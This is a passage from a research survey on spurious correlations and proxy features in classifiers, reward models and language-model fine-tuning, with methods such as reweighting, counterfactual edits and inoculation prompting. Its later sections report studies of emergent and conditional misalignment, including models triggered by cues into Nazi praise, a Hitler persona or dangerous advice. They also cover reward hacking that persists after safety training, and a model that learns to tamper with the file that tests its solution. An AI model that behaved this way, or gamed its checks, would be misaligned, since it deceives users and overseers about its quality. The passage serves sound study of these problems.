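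Balancing each proxy separately, without equalising the 2,048 groups, is also impossible. For each of the ten proxies to fail half the time, the weighted examples would have to average five proxy failures each. A typical dataset of this size has no example on which more than three or four proxies fail.

Some methods penalise the model's use of a proxy directly. In *Causally Motivated Shortcut Removal Using Auxiliary Labels*, Makar, Packer and colleagues (2021) use extra labels that record the shortcut and penalise models that violate the independence implied by a causal account of the task. They report that this produces more robust models than the usual regularisation and makes better use of limited data. The developer doesn't need examples in every group, but does need a label for each proxy.

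New examples can also work far better than weights if the developer controls the proxies. If the developer sets each of the ten proxies at random in the new examples, the majority rule is wrong on half of them and the intended rule on 5%, so about 110 are enough to offset the intended rule's 50 extra errors on the original data. But a large network might still memorise the new examples, and the developer has to know all ten proxies and be able to change them without changing the correct answer.

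## How are counterexamples found or written, and do they work?

Developers who don't know the proxy can look for examples on which it fails, because a model that follows the proxy will get those examples wrong. For a classifier, the simplest approach is to train a model and then give more weight to the examples it gets wrong. For game-playing agents, high regret can similarly be used to identify such cases.

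### Training twice

Liu, Haghgoo and colleagues (2021), in *Just Train Twice*, do this in three steps:

1. Train a first model with equal weights, and stop before it has memorised the exceptions.
2. Collect the training examples that this model gets wrong. Call this set $E$.
3. Train a second model on the same data, with each example in $E$ repeated $\lambda$ times.

In the 1,000-example dataset, a first model that follows the proxy rule makes mistakes on exactly the 40 counterexamples. Any $\lambda$ above about 1.26 then favours the intended rule, without anyone having to label the training examples by group.

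The next table gives worst-group accuracy in per cent. In CivilComments, a model classifies online comments as toxic or not, and the proxy is whether a comment mentions a demographic group such as Muslims or women.

| Dataset | Plain training | Just Train Twice | Group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 72.6 | 86.7 | 91.4 |
| CelebA | 47.2 | 81.1 | 88.9 |
| MultiNLI | 67.9 | 72.6 | 77.7 |
| CivilComments | 57.4 | 69.3 | 69.9 |

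On average, the method closed 75% of the gap between plain training and group DRO, which needs group labels for the whole training set. Average accuracy fell on all four datasets, most on CelebA (from 95.6% to 88.0%). The table probably overstates the gains on images, since plain training did much better on both image datasets when Idrissi and colleagues tuned it well.

The set of mistakes is a rough substitute for group labels. On Waterbirds, it contained 87.5% of the waterbirds on land, which made up 19% of the set but only about 1% of the training data. On MultiNLI, the worst group made up 2.2% of the set, so most of the extra weight went elsewhere, and the gain was the smallest of the four datasets. When Liu and colleagues replaced each mistake on Waterbirds with a random example from the same group, worst-group accuracy hardly changed, falling from 86.7% to 86.0%. The method seems to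 work by bringing the groups closer to balance, and which members of a group get the extra weight seems to matter little.

Training of the first model has to stop at the right time. On Waterbirds, 40 to 60 passes through the data worked well, and accuracy dropped with many fewer or many more. A network that has memorised all its training data makes no mistakes on it, so there are none to collect.

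Upweighting $E$ also amplifies wrong labels. Suppose annotators mislabel 10 of the 480 ordinary A examples as B, and 10 of the 480 ordinary B examples as A. The first model's predictions differ from all 20 wrong labels, so these examples enter $E$ and make up a third of its 60 examples. With $\lambda=24$, the labels on ordinary-looking A examples have a total weight of 470 for A and 240 for B, instead of 470 and 10 without upweighting. If $\lambda$ exceeds 47, the best model classifies these examples as B. Group weights have the same weakness, because a mislabelled example is also put in a minority group. However, a person can check the 60 examples in $E$ much faster than all 1,000.

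The method also needs group labels for tuning. When Liu and colleagues chose the settings by average validation accuracy, worst-group accuracy fell to 62.5% on Waterbirds and 40.6% on CelebA, below plain training in the table. A small labelled set can be enough. Tuning with 119 labelled validation images gave 86.9% on Waterbirds, though half as many gave only 76.0%. Someone still has to know what the proxy is to label even a small set by group.

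### Naming the proxy automatically

Ravuru and Srivastava (2026), in *UNMASK*, try to automate that part for text. Their pipeline has four stages:

1. A language model reads training texts without their labels and suggests surface patterns that might be proxies. It writes each pattern as a line of code that returns true or false for any text.
2. Statistical tests keep the patterns that predict a label in one part of the data and again in another part.
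3. For each remaining pattern, the pipeline checks whether the classifier predicts the associated label too often on counterexamples. If so, a language model edits texts to remove the pattern without changing the meaning, and a second language model checks the edits. The classifier counts as using the pattern if its probability for the associated label reliably drops.
4. The same lines of code sort the training examples into groups, which the developer can balance.

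The pipeline found ten patterns in MultiNLI, including known ones such as negation and word overlap. BERT used nine of them, and RoBERTa, a similar model with more pretraining, used six. Neither used the pattern in which the first sentence contains "always" or "every" and the second contains "never" or "no", even though its odds ratio for the associated label was about 10. A strong correlation in the data is therefore weak evidence that a model relies on it.

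Ravuru and Srivastava also ran the pipeline on film reviews, where opinion words predict the label because the task is about opinions. The statistical tests flagged such words, but the editing stage confirmed none of the 13 patterns it could test. This is reassuring because balancing the data on those words could have removed useful information.

On CivilComments, they used the patterns to build balanced groups and retrained only the last layer. BERT's worst-group accuracy rose from 59.0% to 71.8%, and RoBERTa's from 55.7% to 72.1%. Kirichenko and colleagues had reached 70.1% with hand-labelled groups. The patterns covered six of the eight demographic groups and missed "male" and "female". A simpler search for single words that predict toxicity found only insults. Worst-group accuracy with the resulting groups was 64.8%, or 68.2% after the same statistical tests.

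The better list of patterns didn't always produce the better classifier. Another method trains the main model alongside a small model that is given only the proxies, to make the main model less likely to learn them. Classifiers trained this way scored 69.3% on CivilComments with the single-word list and 66.0% with the UNMASK list.

The same method worked best on HANS, a set of sentence pairs in which word overlap is misleading. A version with added group weights raised BERT's accuracy from 52.4% to 65.0%, while retraining the last layer didn't help. The weights seem to have contributed little, because the version without them came close on HANS and did slightly better on CivilComments.

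The pipeline can only find patterns that fit in a line of code, so it will miss a proxy such as a text's topic or tone. Its balancing stage also needs counterexamples in the data, and if there are none, someone has to write them.

### Editing an example to flip its label

In *Learning the Difference that Makes a Difference with Counterfactually-Augmented Data*, Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton (2019) hired workers to write counterexamples by reversing the sentiment of film reviews, while keeping the text coherent and making no unnecessary changes. One negative review described "one of the worst ever scenes in a sports movie" and gave 3 stars out of 10. The worker changed "worst" to "wildest" and 3 stars to 8, so "sports movie" now appears in both the negative original and the positive rewrite.

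Such edits balance every feature the editor leaves alone, including features nobody has thought of. In the ten-proxy example, the data contained no example on which all ten proxies fail, and reweighting could not create one. An editor can make one from an ordinary example by changing the intended feature and leaving the ten proxies as they are. If editors do this for every example, each combination of proxy values occurs equally often with both answers.

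The results for the reviews roughly match what this argument predicts. A linear model trained on the original reviews treated "romantic" as a sign of a good film and "horror" as a sign of a bad one. Once the training set also included the edited versions, neither word predicted sentiment.

Kaushik and colleagues compared models trained on 1,700 original reviews and their 1,700 edited versions with models trained on 3,400 originals. BERT's accuracy on edited reviews was 95.1% when it was trained with the edits and 86.1% without them. Its accuracy on original reviews was slightly lower with the edits (88.5%, compared with 90.2%). An older type of network improved much more on edited reviews, from 59.6% to 92.0%. But the same group of workers edited both the training and test reviews, so a model could do well partly by learning those workers' habits. Tests on reviews and posts from other sites,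 shown in a table below, are better evidence.

### Valid features that editors leave alone

Joshi and He (2021), in *An Investigation of the (In)effectiveness of Counterfactually Augmented Data*, argue that a model can learn to neglect valid features because an editor who changes only what is necessary leaves many of them unchanged. In their example, the first sentence says that a lady is standing next to her two children, who are eating a pizza. The second says that the two children are eating something, which follows from the first. An editor changes "eating" to "drinking" to produce a contradiction. The word "two" now occurs with both labels, as a proxy would, so the pair encourages the model to rely only on the verb. That model would fail if a later example changed "two" to "three".

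They prove a version of this for linear regression. Suppose the valid features and the proxies are equally informative overall, and the editors change only some of the valid features. If the changed features account for less than about 77% of the valid signal (measured by the squared distance between class averages), the model trained with edits has a higher error on a test where the proxies carry no information than a model trained without edits.

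Their experiments with RoBERTa show the same problem. They sorted the edits in SNLI by type and trained on 1,400 examples at a time. A model trained only on edits that inserted words scored 79.3% on new edits of that type, compared with 74.9% for a model trained on unedited examples. But it did worse than the model trained on unedited examples on edits that replaced single words (67.8% vs. 75.2%) and edits that changed a negation (55.0% vs. 69.3%). Including more types of edit in a training set of the same size improved accuracy on MultiNLI, which draws on other kinds of text.

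Editors' habits can create proxies or strengthen existing ones. Adding "not" is an easy way to make one sentence contradict another, and Joshi and He found that negation predicted contradiction more strongly in the edited data than in the original.

Huang, Liu and Bowman (2020), in *Counterfactually-Augmented SNLI Training Data Does Not Yield Better Generalization Than Unaugmented Data*, compared a training set of 8,300 sentence pairs that included edited pairs with an unedited set of the same size. RoBERTa did no better on MultiNLI when trained on the set with edits, and did worse on sentences with a misleading negation. That set contained about 30% fewer distinct four-word sequences, because each edit repeats most of its original.

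This table compares equal amounts of edited and unedited training data. Figures are accuracy in per cent, and the last row contains only counterexamples to "negation means contradiction".

| Experiments by | Model | Test data | With edits | Without edits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kaushik and colleagues | BERT | Amazon reviews | 85.1 | 80.0 |
| Kaushik and colleagues | BERT | Twitter posts | 82.9 | 79.3 |
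| Kaushik and colleagues | BERT | Yelp reviews | 89.4 | 85.3 |
| Joshi and He | BERT | MultiNLI | 60.2 | 59.7 |
| Joshi and He | RoBERTa | MultiNLI | 70.0 | 73.8 |
| Joshi and He | RoBERTa | MultiNLI, misleading negation | 55.7 | 63.3 |

Edits clearly helped with sentiment, but not with deciding whether one sentence follows from another. This may be because the second task depends on many more kinds of valid feature, such as numbers, places and actions, and a few thousand edits cover them poorly. Joshi and He found that edits to SNLI beat unedited examples only when the training set had fewer than about 2,000 examples.

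### Edits written by language models

Language models can write many more edits than people can, and the edits don't have to be minimal. *NeuroCounterfactuals* (Howard, Singer and colleagues, 2022) used a language model to make looser changes to film reviews. In some settings, these edits improved sentiment classifiers more than edits written by people did.

In *Mitigating Spurious Correlations in NLI via LLM-Synthesized Counterfactuals and Dynamic Balanced Sampling*, Román Jaimes (2025) applied the idea to SNLI, where human edits had helped less than hoped. He first searched for two-word phrases in the second sentence of each pair that strongly predict a label. The phrase "nobody is" occurs 1,784 times with the label "contradiction" and never with another label. Importance weights can't balance this phrase because the dataset has no counterexample to weight.

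A language model then rewrote the first sentence of each selected pair to change the label, leaving the second sentence as it was. In one pair, the second sentence says that some boys are outside, and the model made this false by moving their trampoline inside. Two other runs of language models judged each edit, and Román Jaimes kept only the edits that both accepted.

This produced 14,631 new examples. He trained on these, their originals and an equal number of random SNLI examples, which he redrew before each pass through the data. To measure the effect, he counted how often a small classifier got both halves of an edited pair right. A model that reads only the second sentence would score zero, since that sentence is the same in both halves.

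| Training | Both halves right | Accuracy on ordinary SNLI |
|---|---|---|
| Before the edits | 63.5% | 89.4% |
| Edited pairs only | 81.0% | 84.1% |
| Edited pairs and fresh ordinary examples | 81.0% | 88.4% |

Mixing in ordinary examples clearly prevented most of the loss in ordinary accuracy. It's harder to tell how far the improvement in the first column generalises, because the test pairs came from the same pipeline as the training pairs and targeted the same kinds of phrase. Román Jaimes didn't compare the edits with an equal number of additional unedited examples, or test the classifier on other datasets, where the human edits to SNLI had failed to help.

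### The price of an edit

Editing can be cheaper than searching for natural counterexamples. If a share $m$ of examples are counterexamples, a developer has to check $1/m$ examples to find one. Editing therefore takes less time whenever

$$\text{time to check one example}>m\times\text{time to edit one example}$$

Kaushik and colleagues paid workers $0.65 to edit each review, which took about five minutes. With $m=4\%$, editing is faster than searching for existing counterexamples if it takes more than 12 seconds to tell whether the proxy fails in a review. At the same pay, the 920 counterexamples needed to balance the 1,000-example dataset would cost about $600, plus the cost of checking them.

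Reweighting needs no new text, so a fair comparison with editing would spend the editing budget on more ordinary examples and then weight them. None of these text-editing studies makes that comparison. Huang and colleagues come closest, comparing edits with unweighted ordinary examples. They conclude that crowdsourcing edits for training has no obvious value if an edit takes as long as writing a new example. That conclusion is less relevant now that a language model can write thousands of edits, though it can also write ordinary examples.

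### Counterexamples for reward models

A reward model gives a score $r$ to an answer, and developers use it to train or select the outputs of a language model. It usually learns from pairs of answers in which a person preferred one. In the standard formula, the probability that answer 1 wins is

$$P(\text{answer 1 preferred})=\sigma(r_1-r_2),\qquad \sigma(z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

The intended objective is to score answers by quality. If the answers people prefer tend to be longer or have more bullet points, length and formatting become proxies for quality. A counterexample is a pair in which the better answer is shorter or plainer.

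Ravuru and Srivastava ran the first two stages of UNMASK on RewardBench 2, a collection of preference pairs for testing reward models. In the subset on safety, an apologetic refusal predicted the label every time it occurred. Length and formatting were the main patterns in the subset on staying focused, and headings predicted the label in the subset on factual accuracy. In the subset on following precise instructions, none of the 95 candidate patterns passed the tests.

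The pipeline had no reward model to test, so these results describe only the data. Some of the patterns may be part of the intended objective, since refusing is often the right response to a dangerous request. But a reward model could use such patterns to score higher on RewardBench 2, so a higher score on this test doesn't prove that the model relies less on proxies.

Srivastava, Singh and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics*, add two kinds of pair to the training data. Their method, Crome, works as follows:

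1. A language model lists the attributes that make an answer good, such as factual accuracy and relevance.
2. It rewrites existing answers to make one attribute better or worse. The original and the rewrite form a pair, and the better version is the preferred one.
3. The developers take pairs of answers, both original and rewritten, and attach them to an unrelated question. They label these pairs as ties.
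4. They keep the new pairs on which an ordinary reward model is wrong or unsure, and train on these together with the original data.

The ties work without anyone naming the proxy. Suppose a long and a short answer about volcanoes both appear under a question about tax forms. Neither is any use, so if the long one scores higher, the difference must come from something other than its relevance to the question. The loss for a tie is

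$$-\tfrac12\left[\log\sigma(r_1-r_2)+\log\sigma(r_2-r_1)\right]$$

which is lowest, at 0.69, when the scores are equal, and rises to 1.13 when they differ by 2. Ties also correct a side effect of the rewrites. Making an answer clearer may make it longer too, so the rewritten pairs alone could teach the model to like length.

The next table gives average accuracy on RewardBench, the predecessor of RewardBench 2. RRM is an earlier method that also adds pairs to the training data.

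| Base model and format | Plain training | RRM | Crome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B, sees both answers together | 81.2 | 82.5 | 87.8 |
| Gemma-2-9B, scores each answer separately | 79.1 | 83.5 | 85.5 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, sees both answers together | 78.2 | 82.0 | 83.2 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, scores each answer separately | 72.7 | 78.2 | 80.8 |

Most of the gain over RRM came from questions about safety and reasoning. On ordinary chat, Crome usually did slightly worse than RRM.

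Srivastava and colleagues also used reWordBench, which changes the wording or adds irrelevant material without changing which answer is better. With Gemma-2-9B comparing both answers, Crome beat the other methods on 21 of the 23 kinds of change. Its accuracy was 19.8% lower than on RewardBench, while RRM's was 21.5% lower. Crome is therefore only a little less sensitive to these changes than RRM, and much of its lead on reWordBench comes from being more accurate before the changes.

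Training on the quality pairs without any ties did worse than every version with ties. Ties with an unrelated question gave the best results on RewardBench. On reWordBench, the best ties came from rewriting the worse answer to match the better one's content while keeping its own style. When the weaker Gemma-3-27B wrote the pairs instead of Gemini 2.0 Flash, Crome's lead over RRM on RewardBench shrank from 5.3 points to 2.6.

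### Using edits to set weights

Edits can also tell a developer which existing examples to weight. Liu, Miao and colleagues (2026), in *DynaCF*, use simple programmed rules to remove formatting, padding and stock phrases from the preferred answer in each pair. They then measure how much its lead over the rejected answer changes. If the change in the lead is $s$, the pair gets the weight

$$w=\max(0.1,\;1-s)$$

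with a further reduction if the rejected answer now wins. For example, if an answer leads by 1.2 with its bullet points and by 0.7 without them, the weight falls to 0.5. The edited answers serve only to set the weights, and the reward model never trains on them as new pairs.

Accuracy on the hard questions in RM-Bench, where surface features are a poor guide to quality, rose from 41.3% to 50.0% for a 4-billion-parameter model and from 49.8% to 54.4% for an 8-billion-parameter model. The larger model barely improved on RewardBench 2 overall (67.9% to 68.0%).

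Liu, Miao and colleagues had to update the weights as the model trained. When they calculated them only once, before training, accuracy on the hard questions fell to 38.5%, below plain training. In Just Train Twice, by contrast, collecting the mistakes again every 10 passes reduced worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds to 77.1%, while doing so every 50 passes gave 88.6%. The two methods may differ because a model's mistakes can have many causes, whereas removing the bullet points directly tests whether the model currently relies on them.

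DynaCF uses edited answers to set weights, while Crome uses them as training data. Neither study's main experiments compare the two approaches directly. The studies also use different base models and preference data, so comparing their gains can't show which approach works better.

In *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF*, Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026) avoid writing counterexamples. Their reward model splits its internal representation into two parts and calculates the score from only one of them, while an additional training objective removes information about people's preferences from the other. To test it, they added the opening "Sure, here is the response:" as a proxy to 80% of the preferred answers and 20% of the rejected ones in the training data. On test pairs where the opening appeared equally often in preferred and rejected answers, training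 on this data reduced a standard reward model's accuracy by 11.4 points and theirs by 1.7.

In about 64% of those training pairs, only the preferred answer has the opening, and in about 4%, only the rejected answer has it. Giving the 4% sixteen times the weight would therefore balance this proxy without new text or a new architecture. The main experiments compare the method with other ways of training the representation, but not with this simpler remedy.

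## What happens when a language model's fine-tuning data are rebalanced?

Developers first train a language model to predict text and then fine-tune it on examples of how an assistant should respond. This later stage, post-training, combines many datasets built for different purposes, such as writing code or refusing dangerous requests. Each dataset has its own vocabulary and layout, which the model can learn to use as proxies for the behaviour a request calls for. Developers can try to stop the model from relying on such a proxy by adding good examples, but the result depends heavily on the contexts those examples come from.

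### Correlations between separate datasets

In *Chunky Post-Training*, Murray, Qi and colleagues (2026) traced several of these proxies in Tülu 3, a fine-tuned version of Llama 3.1. The research institute Ai2 made Tülu 3 and published all of its roughly 940,000 fine-tuning examples. "Elucidate" occurs about 2,000 times in these examples, and 85% of those occurrences are in one coding dataset. When a request uses elaborate vocabulary, Tülu 3 sometimes writes unwanted code. Another 220 examples teach the model that Ai2 made it, and it sometimes claims that Ai2 made other companies' models too.

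Nobody planned these correlations, so developers are unlikely to test for them. Murray and colleagues built a search tool, SURF, that looks for prompts which bring out a given fault, such as contradicting a user who is right. It repeats three steps:

1. Draw up to five prompt features, such as "is in Russian" or "allows only yes or no as an answer", and have a language model write a prompt with all of them.
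2. Get the tested model's answer, and have another model score from 0 to 100 how clearly it shows the fault.
3. Keep the highest-scoring prompts. Weight each feature by the total score of the kept prompts that contain it, and use these weights for the next draw.

The search therefore concentrates on features associated with failures, much as regret-based training concentrates on levels where an agent does badly. For each model, Murray and colleagues examined the search's final 75 prompts. In the search for unwarranted contradiction, 85% of these prompts produced the fault in Tülu 3, 52% in Claude Haiku 4.5, 23% in GPT-5.1 and 9% in Claude Opus 4.5. Haiku, for instance, replied that 5+8=13 was incorrect and that the correct answer was 5+8=13. These percentages come from a deliberate search for faults, which are much rarer in ordinary use. Even so, when the researchers reworded the prompts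 and sampled many answers to each version, the faults typically recurred in tens of per cent of the answers.

A second tool, TURF, traces a fault to the training data. A language model lists ten features of every training prompt and ten of every response. Given a faulty answer, TURF finds the 1,000 response features in the training data that are most similar to the fault and counts how often each prompt feature accompanies them. Of the features in the prompt that led to the faulty answer, the one with the highest count is the likely trigger. For the unwanted code, prompts with formal and elaborate vocabulary accounted for 831 of the 1,000 matches.

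### True claims in the same format

A high count is only a correlation, so Murray and colleagues also retrained models on altered data. One of Tülu 3's datasets has about 11,000 prompts that teach the model to push back against users. In about 250 of them, the user asks when someone invented something they didn't invent, such as when James Watt invented the airplane, and the response corrects the mistake. These corrections are all accurate, but they fit both "reject false claims" and "reject claims in this format". When someone asked Tülu 3 when Benjamin Franklin invented the lightning rod, its response wrongly denied that he had.

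The researchers varied the number of false claims in the training data and added different numbers of true claims in the same format, with correct answers. Removing false claims and adding true ones both made the model reject fewer true claims. Every version of the model still rejected more than 90% of false claims, so the added examples taught it to rely more on whether a claim was true, rather than just making it more agreeable. Leaving out the rest of the pushback dataset also reduced rejections of true claims, so the 250 examples weren't the only cause of these errors.

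A simpler experiment shows how closely a model can follow the proportions in its data. In Tülu 3's training data, 93% of the responses to one kind of two-part maths question include the phrase "I hope it is correct". Murray and colleagues trained models on these responses, varying the proportion that included the phrase. The models used the phrase more or less often depending on that proportion, and never used it if the training data didn't include it.

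Later training doesn't reliably remove such habits. After learning to imitate example responses, Tülu 3 was trained on pairs of better and worse answers, and then with reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers. These stages strengthened some habits and weakened others, but generally didn't remove them. The habits also appeared in the 70-billion and 405-billion parameter versions, which were fine-tuned on the same examples.

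### Benign examples from other contexts

Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional misalignment*, got less encouraging results with a more serious fault, *emergent misalignment*. This is when a model fine-tuned on one narrow kind of bad behaviour starts to misbehave much more widely. For example, after GPT-4o was fine-tuned to write insecure code without warning the user, it also praised Nazis and gave dangerous medical advice. One proposed remedy is to dilute the bad examples with benign ones.

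To test this, Dubiński and colleagues generated recipes for 3,000 fish or seafood dishes and 3,000 other dishes. They fine-tuned models on mixtures in which every fish recipe contained something poisonous and every other recipe was safe. They then asked the models general questions, each in an ordinary version and a version with a fish or sea theme.

When poisonous recipes made up 20% of the fine-tuning data, GPT-4o gave no misaligned answers to the ordinary questions. However, 8.7% of its answers were misaligned when the user was bored on a fishing trip, and 4.3% were when the user wanted to make a quick buck in the maritime industry. This is *conditional behaviour*, which appears only when the input contains cues from part of the training data. GPT-4.1, however, also gave some misaligned answers to ordinary questions.

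The next experiment mixed insecure code with helpful chat responses on other subjects. The table shows the percentage of misaligned answers to eight general questions, with and without a system prompt (a standing instruction before the user's message) that made the model format its answer as a Python string.

| Model | Insecure code in the mix | Without the coding prompt | With the coding prompt |
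|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 20% | Under 0.4 | 22.3 |
| GPT-4o | 90% | Under 0.4 | 25.0 |
| GPT-4.1 | 20% | Under 2.1 | 31.2 |
| GPT-4.1 | 90% | Under 2.1 | 43.3 |

A developer who tested GPT-4o only with the ordinary questions would have concluded that even 10% benign data was nearly enough to solve the problem.

Dubiński and colleagues also trained GPT-4o on insecure code alone and then on 10,000 benign chat examples, which worked much better. With the coding prompt, only 0.41% of the answers were misaligned, about ten times the rate without it. The original GPT-4o gave no misaligned answers, so the later training had not completely removed the effect. Most of the remaining misaligned answers came from two of the eight questions.

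### Why the context of the good examples matters

The most likely explanation for the difference between these results is that Murray and colleagues added good behaviour in the context where the fault occurred, and Dubiński and colleagues didn't. Their benign data contained no secure code or safe fish recipes, so the training data still showed only bad behaviour in those contexts. This is an inference, since neither study directly compared the two kinds of benign data.

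A short calculation supports it. Suppose that in context $c$ the training data contain $n_{\text{bad}}$ examples of bad behaviour and $n_{\text{good}}$ of good behaviour, and that nothing else in the input separates them. If the model gives bad behaviour the probability $p$ in that context, the usual training loss for these examples is

$$-n_{\text{bad}}\log p-n_{\text{good}}\log(1-p)$$

which is lowest at

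$$p=\frac{n_{\text{bad}}}{n_{\text{bad}}+n_{\text{good}}}$$

The formula doesn't include examples from other contexts. In a hypothetical dataset of 200 insecure coding examples and 800 benign chats, adding more benign chats therefore lowers the overall share of bad behaviour but doesn't change its share within coding.

| Training data | Bad behaviour overall | Bad behaviour within coding |
|---|---|---|
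| 200 insecure coding examples, 800 chats | 20% | 100% |
| The same, plus 10,000 chats | 1.8% | 100% |
| The same as the first row, plus 200 secure coding examples | 16.7% | 50% |
| The same as the first row, plus 1,800 secure coding examples | 7.1% | 10% |

This fits the small difference between GPT-4o fine-tuned on 20% insecure code and on 90%, because in both cases all the coding examples were insecure. But the formula assumes a model can learn each context separately, and real models carry some of what they learn from one context to another. Otherwise, 10,000 later chats couldn't have reduced misalignment under the coding prompt so much.

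*Homeopathic Learning* (2026) shows that adding good examples from neighbouring contexts can make a model's behaviour worse. A teacher model instructed to answer in German generated lists of numbers for a user named Michael. A student model trained only on these lists still answered in English. When the researchers mixed in lists for other names, generated by a teacher without the German instruction, the student began answering in German if the prompt contained the name Michael, and in English otherwise. The added lists made the name useful for predicting the numbers. Adding lists for Michael from the teacher without the instruction would presumably have weakened the link between his name and German, though the student might instead have learned a subtler cue.

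Azarbal, Clarke and colleagues provide more direct evidence in *Selective Generalization* (2025). They trained Gemma 2B, a small model, to find greatest common divisors. In some training examples, the user proposed an answer, which was always right, and asked for confirmation. Confirming the user's answer was therefore always correct in training, and the model became more likely to confirm wrong answers, including ones about capital cities and medicine.

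The researchers then added examples in which the assistant corrected users who were wrong. Corrections about divisors protected the model from confirming wrong divisors, but corrections about other subjects didn't. The results varied a lot between runs, but the pattern matches what the explanation predicts.

In the other main experiment, a model learned to give bad medical advice, and the aim was to keep it well behaved on other subjects using about 300 examples of good behaviour. Mixing these examples into the training data wasn't enough. Giving them enough extra weight to prevent the wider misalignment made the model worse at what it was supposed to learn. Penalising changes to the model's original output probabilities on these examples gave a better trade-off.

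In a toy task, Gemma 2B first learned to assign colours to points according to a trigger word from one of seven categories. The researchers then reversed some of the colours for words about positive emotions only, and the model's accuracy on every other category fell to zero. Adding examples with one word from another category mostly repaired the answers for that word alone. Adding examples with five words from a category also improved accuracy in categories absent from the added data. The variety of examples within a category may therefore matter as much as their number.

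A larger experiment at Anthropic, which Dubiński and colleagues discuss, supports the same conclusion. Its models had learned to exploit flawed rewards and become more widely misaligned. Safety training on chat-style prompts removed the misalignment on chat-style tests, but up to 70% of it remained on some tests in which the models acted as agents.

Researchers could test this explanation directly with the fish recipes, because Dubiński and colleagues generated a safe and a poisonous recipe for each dish. The test would fix the number of poisonous fish recipes and the total amount of benign data, and vary only how many benign recipes contain fish. If the explanation is right, misaligned answers to sea-themed questions should become much rarer as the number of safe fish recipes grows. If only the amount of benign data matters, the rate should stay about the same.

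Even a positive result might be weaker than the one with inventions. Tülu 3's rejections were correct, and adding true claims let the model learn which claims to reject. The poisonous recipes, by contrast, are wrong examples. Adding safe fish recipes can reduce their influence, but no intended rule explains why some fish dishes contain poison. Deleting the poisonous recipes would be better, if the developer can find them.

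### Naming the proxy in the training prompt

A developer who knows what the proxy is but has no counterexamples can use the method described in *Inoculation Prompting* (Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues, 2025). The developer adds an instruction to every training prompt telling the model to follow the proxy, and leaves the instruction out when the model is in use.

In one of their tests, Llama 3 8B had to predict the sentiment of restaurant reviews on a scale from 0 to 4. In training, reviews that mentioned ambiance always scored 3 or 4 and all others scored 0 to 2. In the test data, reviews that mentioned ambiance had lower scores, so a model that relied on the proxy did badly. A typical inoculation prompt was "Reviews with the ambiance category have higher sentiment than other reviews."

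The best of six such prompts recovered most of the accuracy that the model lost by training on biased data instead of reviews without the correlation. Training on unbiased data still worked better, but inoculation added only one sentence to each prompt. Sentences about an unrelated feature, such as shoe size, worked much less well. Telling an ordinarily trained model at test time that any review can have any score made little difference.

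Wichers and colleagues explain the effect with a rough model. Let $T$ measure how strongly a model shows an unwanted trait, such as following the ambiance proxy. Then

$$T_{\text{after}}-T_{\text{before}}=k\,(T_{\text{data}}-T_{\text{prompted}})$$

The left side is how much training changes the model's behaviour under ordinary prompts. $T_{\text{data}}$ is the trait's level in the training responses, $T_{\text{prompted}}$ is its level in the untrained model with the inoculation prompt, and $k$ measures how well the effect of training carries over to ordinary prompts. Suppose the trait is at 90 in the data and at 10 in the untrained model, and $k=1$. Training without inoculation raises it by 80. If the inoculation prompt alone brings the trait to 80, training with it raises the trait by only 10, because the prompt already accounts for most of what the model would otherwise learn.

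The formula predicts that prompts which bring out the proxy more strongly before training should protect better against it. The correlation between how strongly a prompt brought out the proxy and how well it protected was 0.90 in the restaurant test, but only 0.57 to 0.69 in three other tests. The method can suppress wanted traits. When Wichers and colleagues tried to teach a model empathy but not playfulness, inoculating against playfulness also stopped it from learning empathy, probably because playful responses tend to be empathetic.

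### Proxies that remain behind a prompt

Inoculation works partly by making the behaviour conditional. When Wichers and colleagues put the statement about ambiance back into the test prompts, the inoculated model relied on the proxy more than a model trained without inoculation. In several of their other tests, though, inoculation didn't make models more likely to obey a request for the unwanted behaviour.

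Dubiński and colleagues found much stronger cases. They fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on 3,000 ordinary examples and 90 answers that matched Adolf Hitler's biography. All 90 questions specified an unusual answer format. Without inoculation, the model called itself Hitler in 31% of its answers when someone asked for its name in that format.

The researchers then trained ten models with the prompt "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character". In nine of them, this removed most or almost all of the behaviour when the prompt was absent, but those models gave Hitler's name nearly every time when it was present. Prompts that shared a few of its words could also trigger the behaviour, as could an instruction never to adopt unexpected characters. The effect varied a lot between models, and with a different inoculation prompt, a much narrower range of prompts triggered the behaviour.

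How developers generate the training responses also matters. In one experiment, GPT-4.1 learned to give wrong answers to trivia questions under an inoculation prompt that described this behaviour. Afterwards, 21.6% of its answers to unrelated questions were misaligned when another model had written the training responses, and 11.6% when GPT-4.1 had written them itself. Including written reasoning in the training responses also helped. In a similar experiment with DeepSeek-V3.1, the rate fell from 18.4% to 3.1%, although part of that drop came from a change in response format.

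### Training on the model's own answers

If a model relies on a proxy in only some of its answers, developers might hope to reduce that reliance by training it to answer more consistently. Africa and Mani (2026), in *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*, tried this on a version of the restaurant test. Five of their methods generate new answers from the model, select or revise them (for example, by choosing the most confident one), and then train the model on the result.

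These methods had no systematic effect on the ambiance proxy. About half of the 173 runs reduced the model's errors and about half increased them. This would be expected if the model's own answers contain the proxy, because training on those answers gives the model no information about when the proxy fails.

Two other methods use paired prompts, with and without a misleading cue. One trains the model to give the same answer to both, and it reduced misaligned answers by an average of 13.2 percentage points. The other matches the model's internal activations on the two prompts, and it increased misaligned answers by 9.5 points. Neither result was statistically significant.

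Consistency training reduced exploitation of flawed rewards, but it usually made models more likely to confirm users' wrong answers. Africa and Mani suggest that it suppresses inconsistent faults and reinforces consistent ones. Reliably following a proxy is a consistent fault, so consistency training alone is a poor substitute for counterexamples.

### Correct behaviour during reinforcement learning

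Few experiments seem to have added counterexamples during the reinforcement learning of language models. One difficulty is that the reward may favour the proxy. *Countdown-Code* (Khalifa et al., 2026) studies this with an environment in which a model must solve an arithmetic problem but can also edit the file that tests its solution. The training reward depends on passing the test, so adding more of these problems would only give the model more practice at editing the file.

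Khalifa and colleagues found that a model could learn to tamper with its test when just 1% of the earlier fine-tuning examples showed a model doing so, and that the behaviour came back during reinforcement learning.

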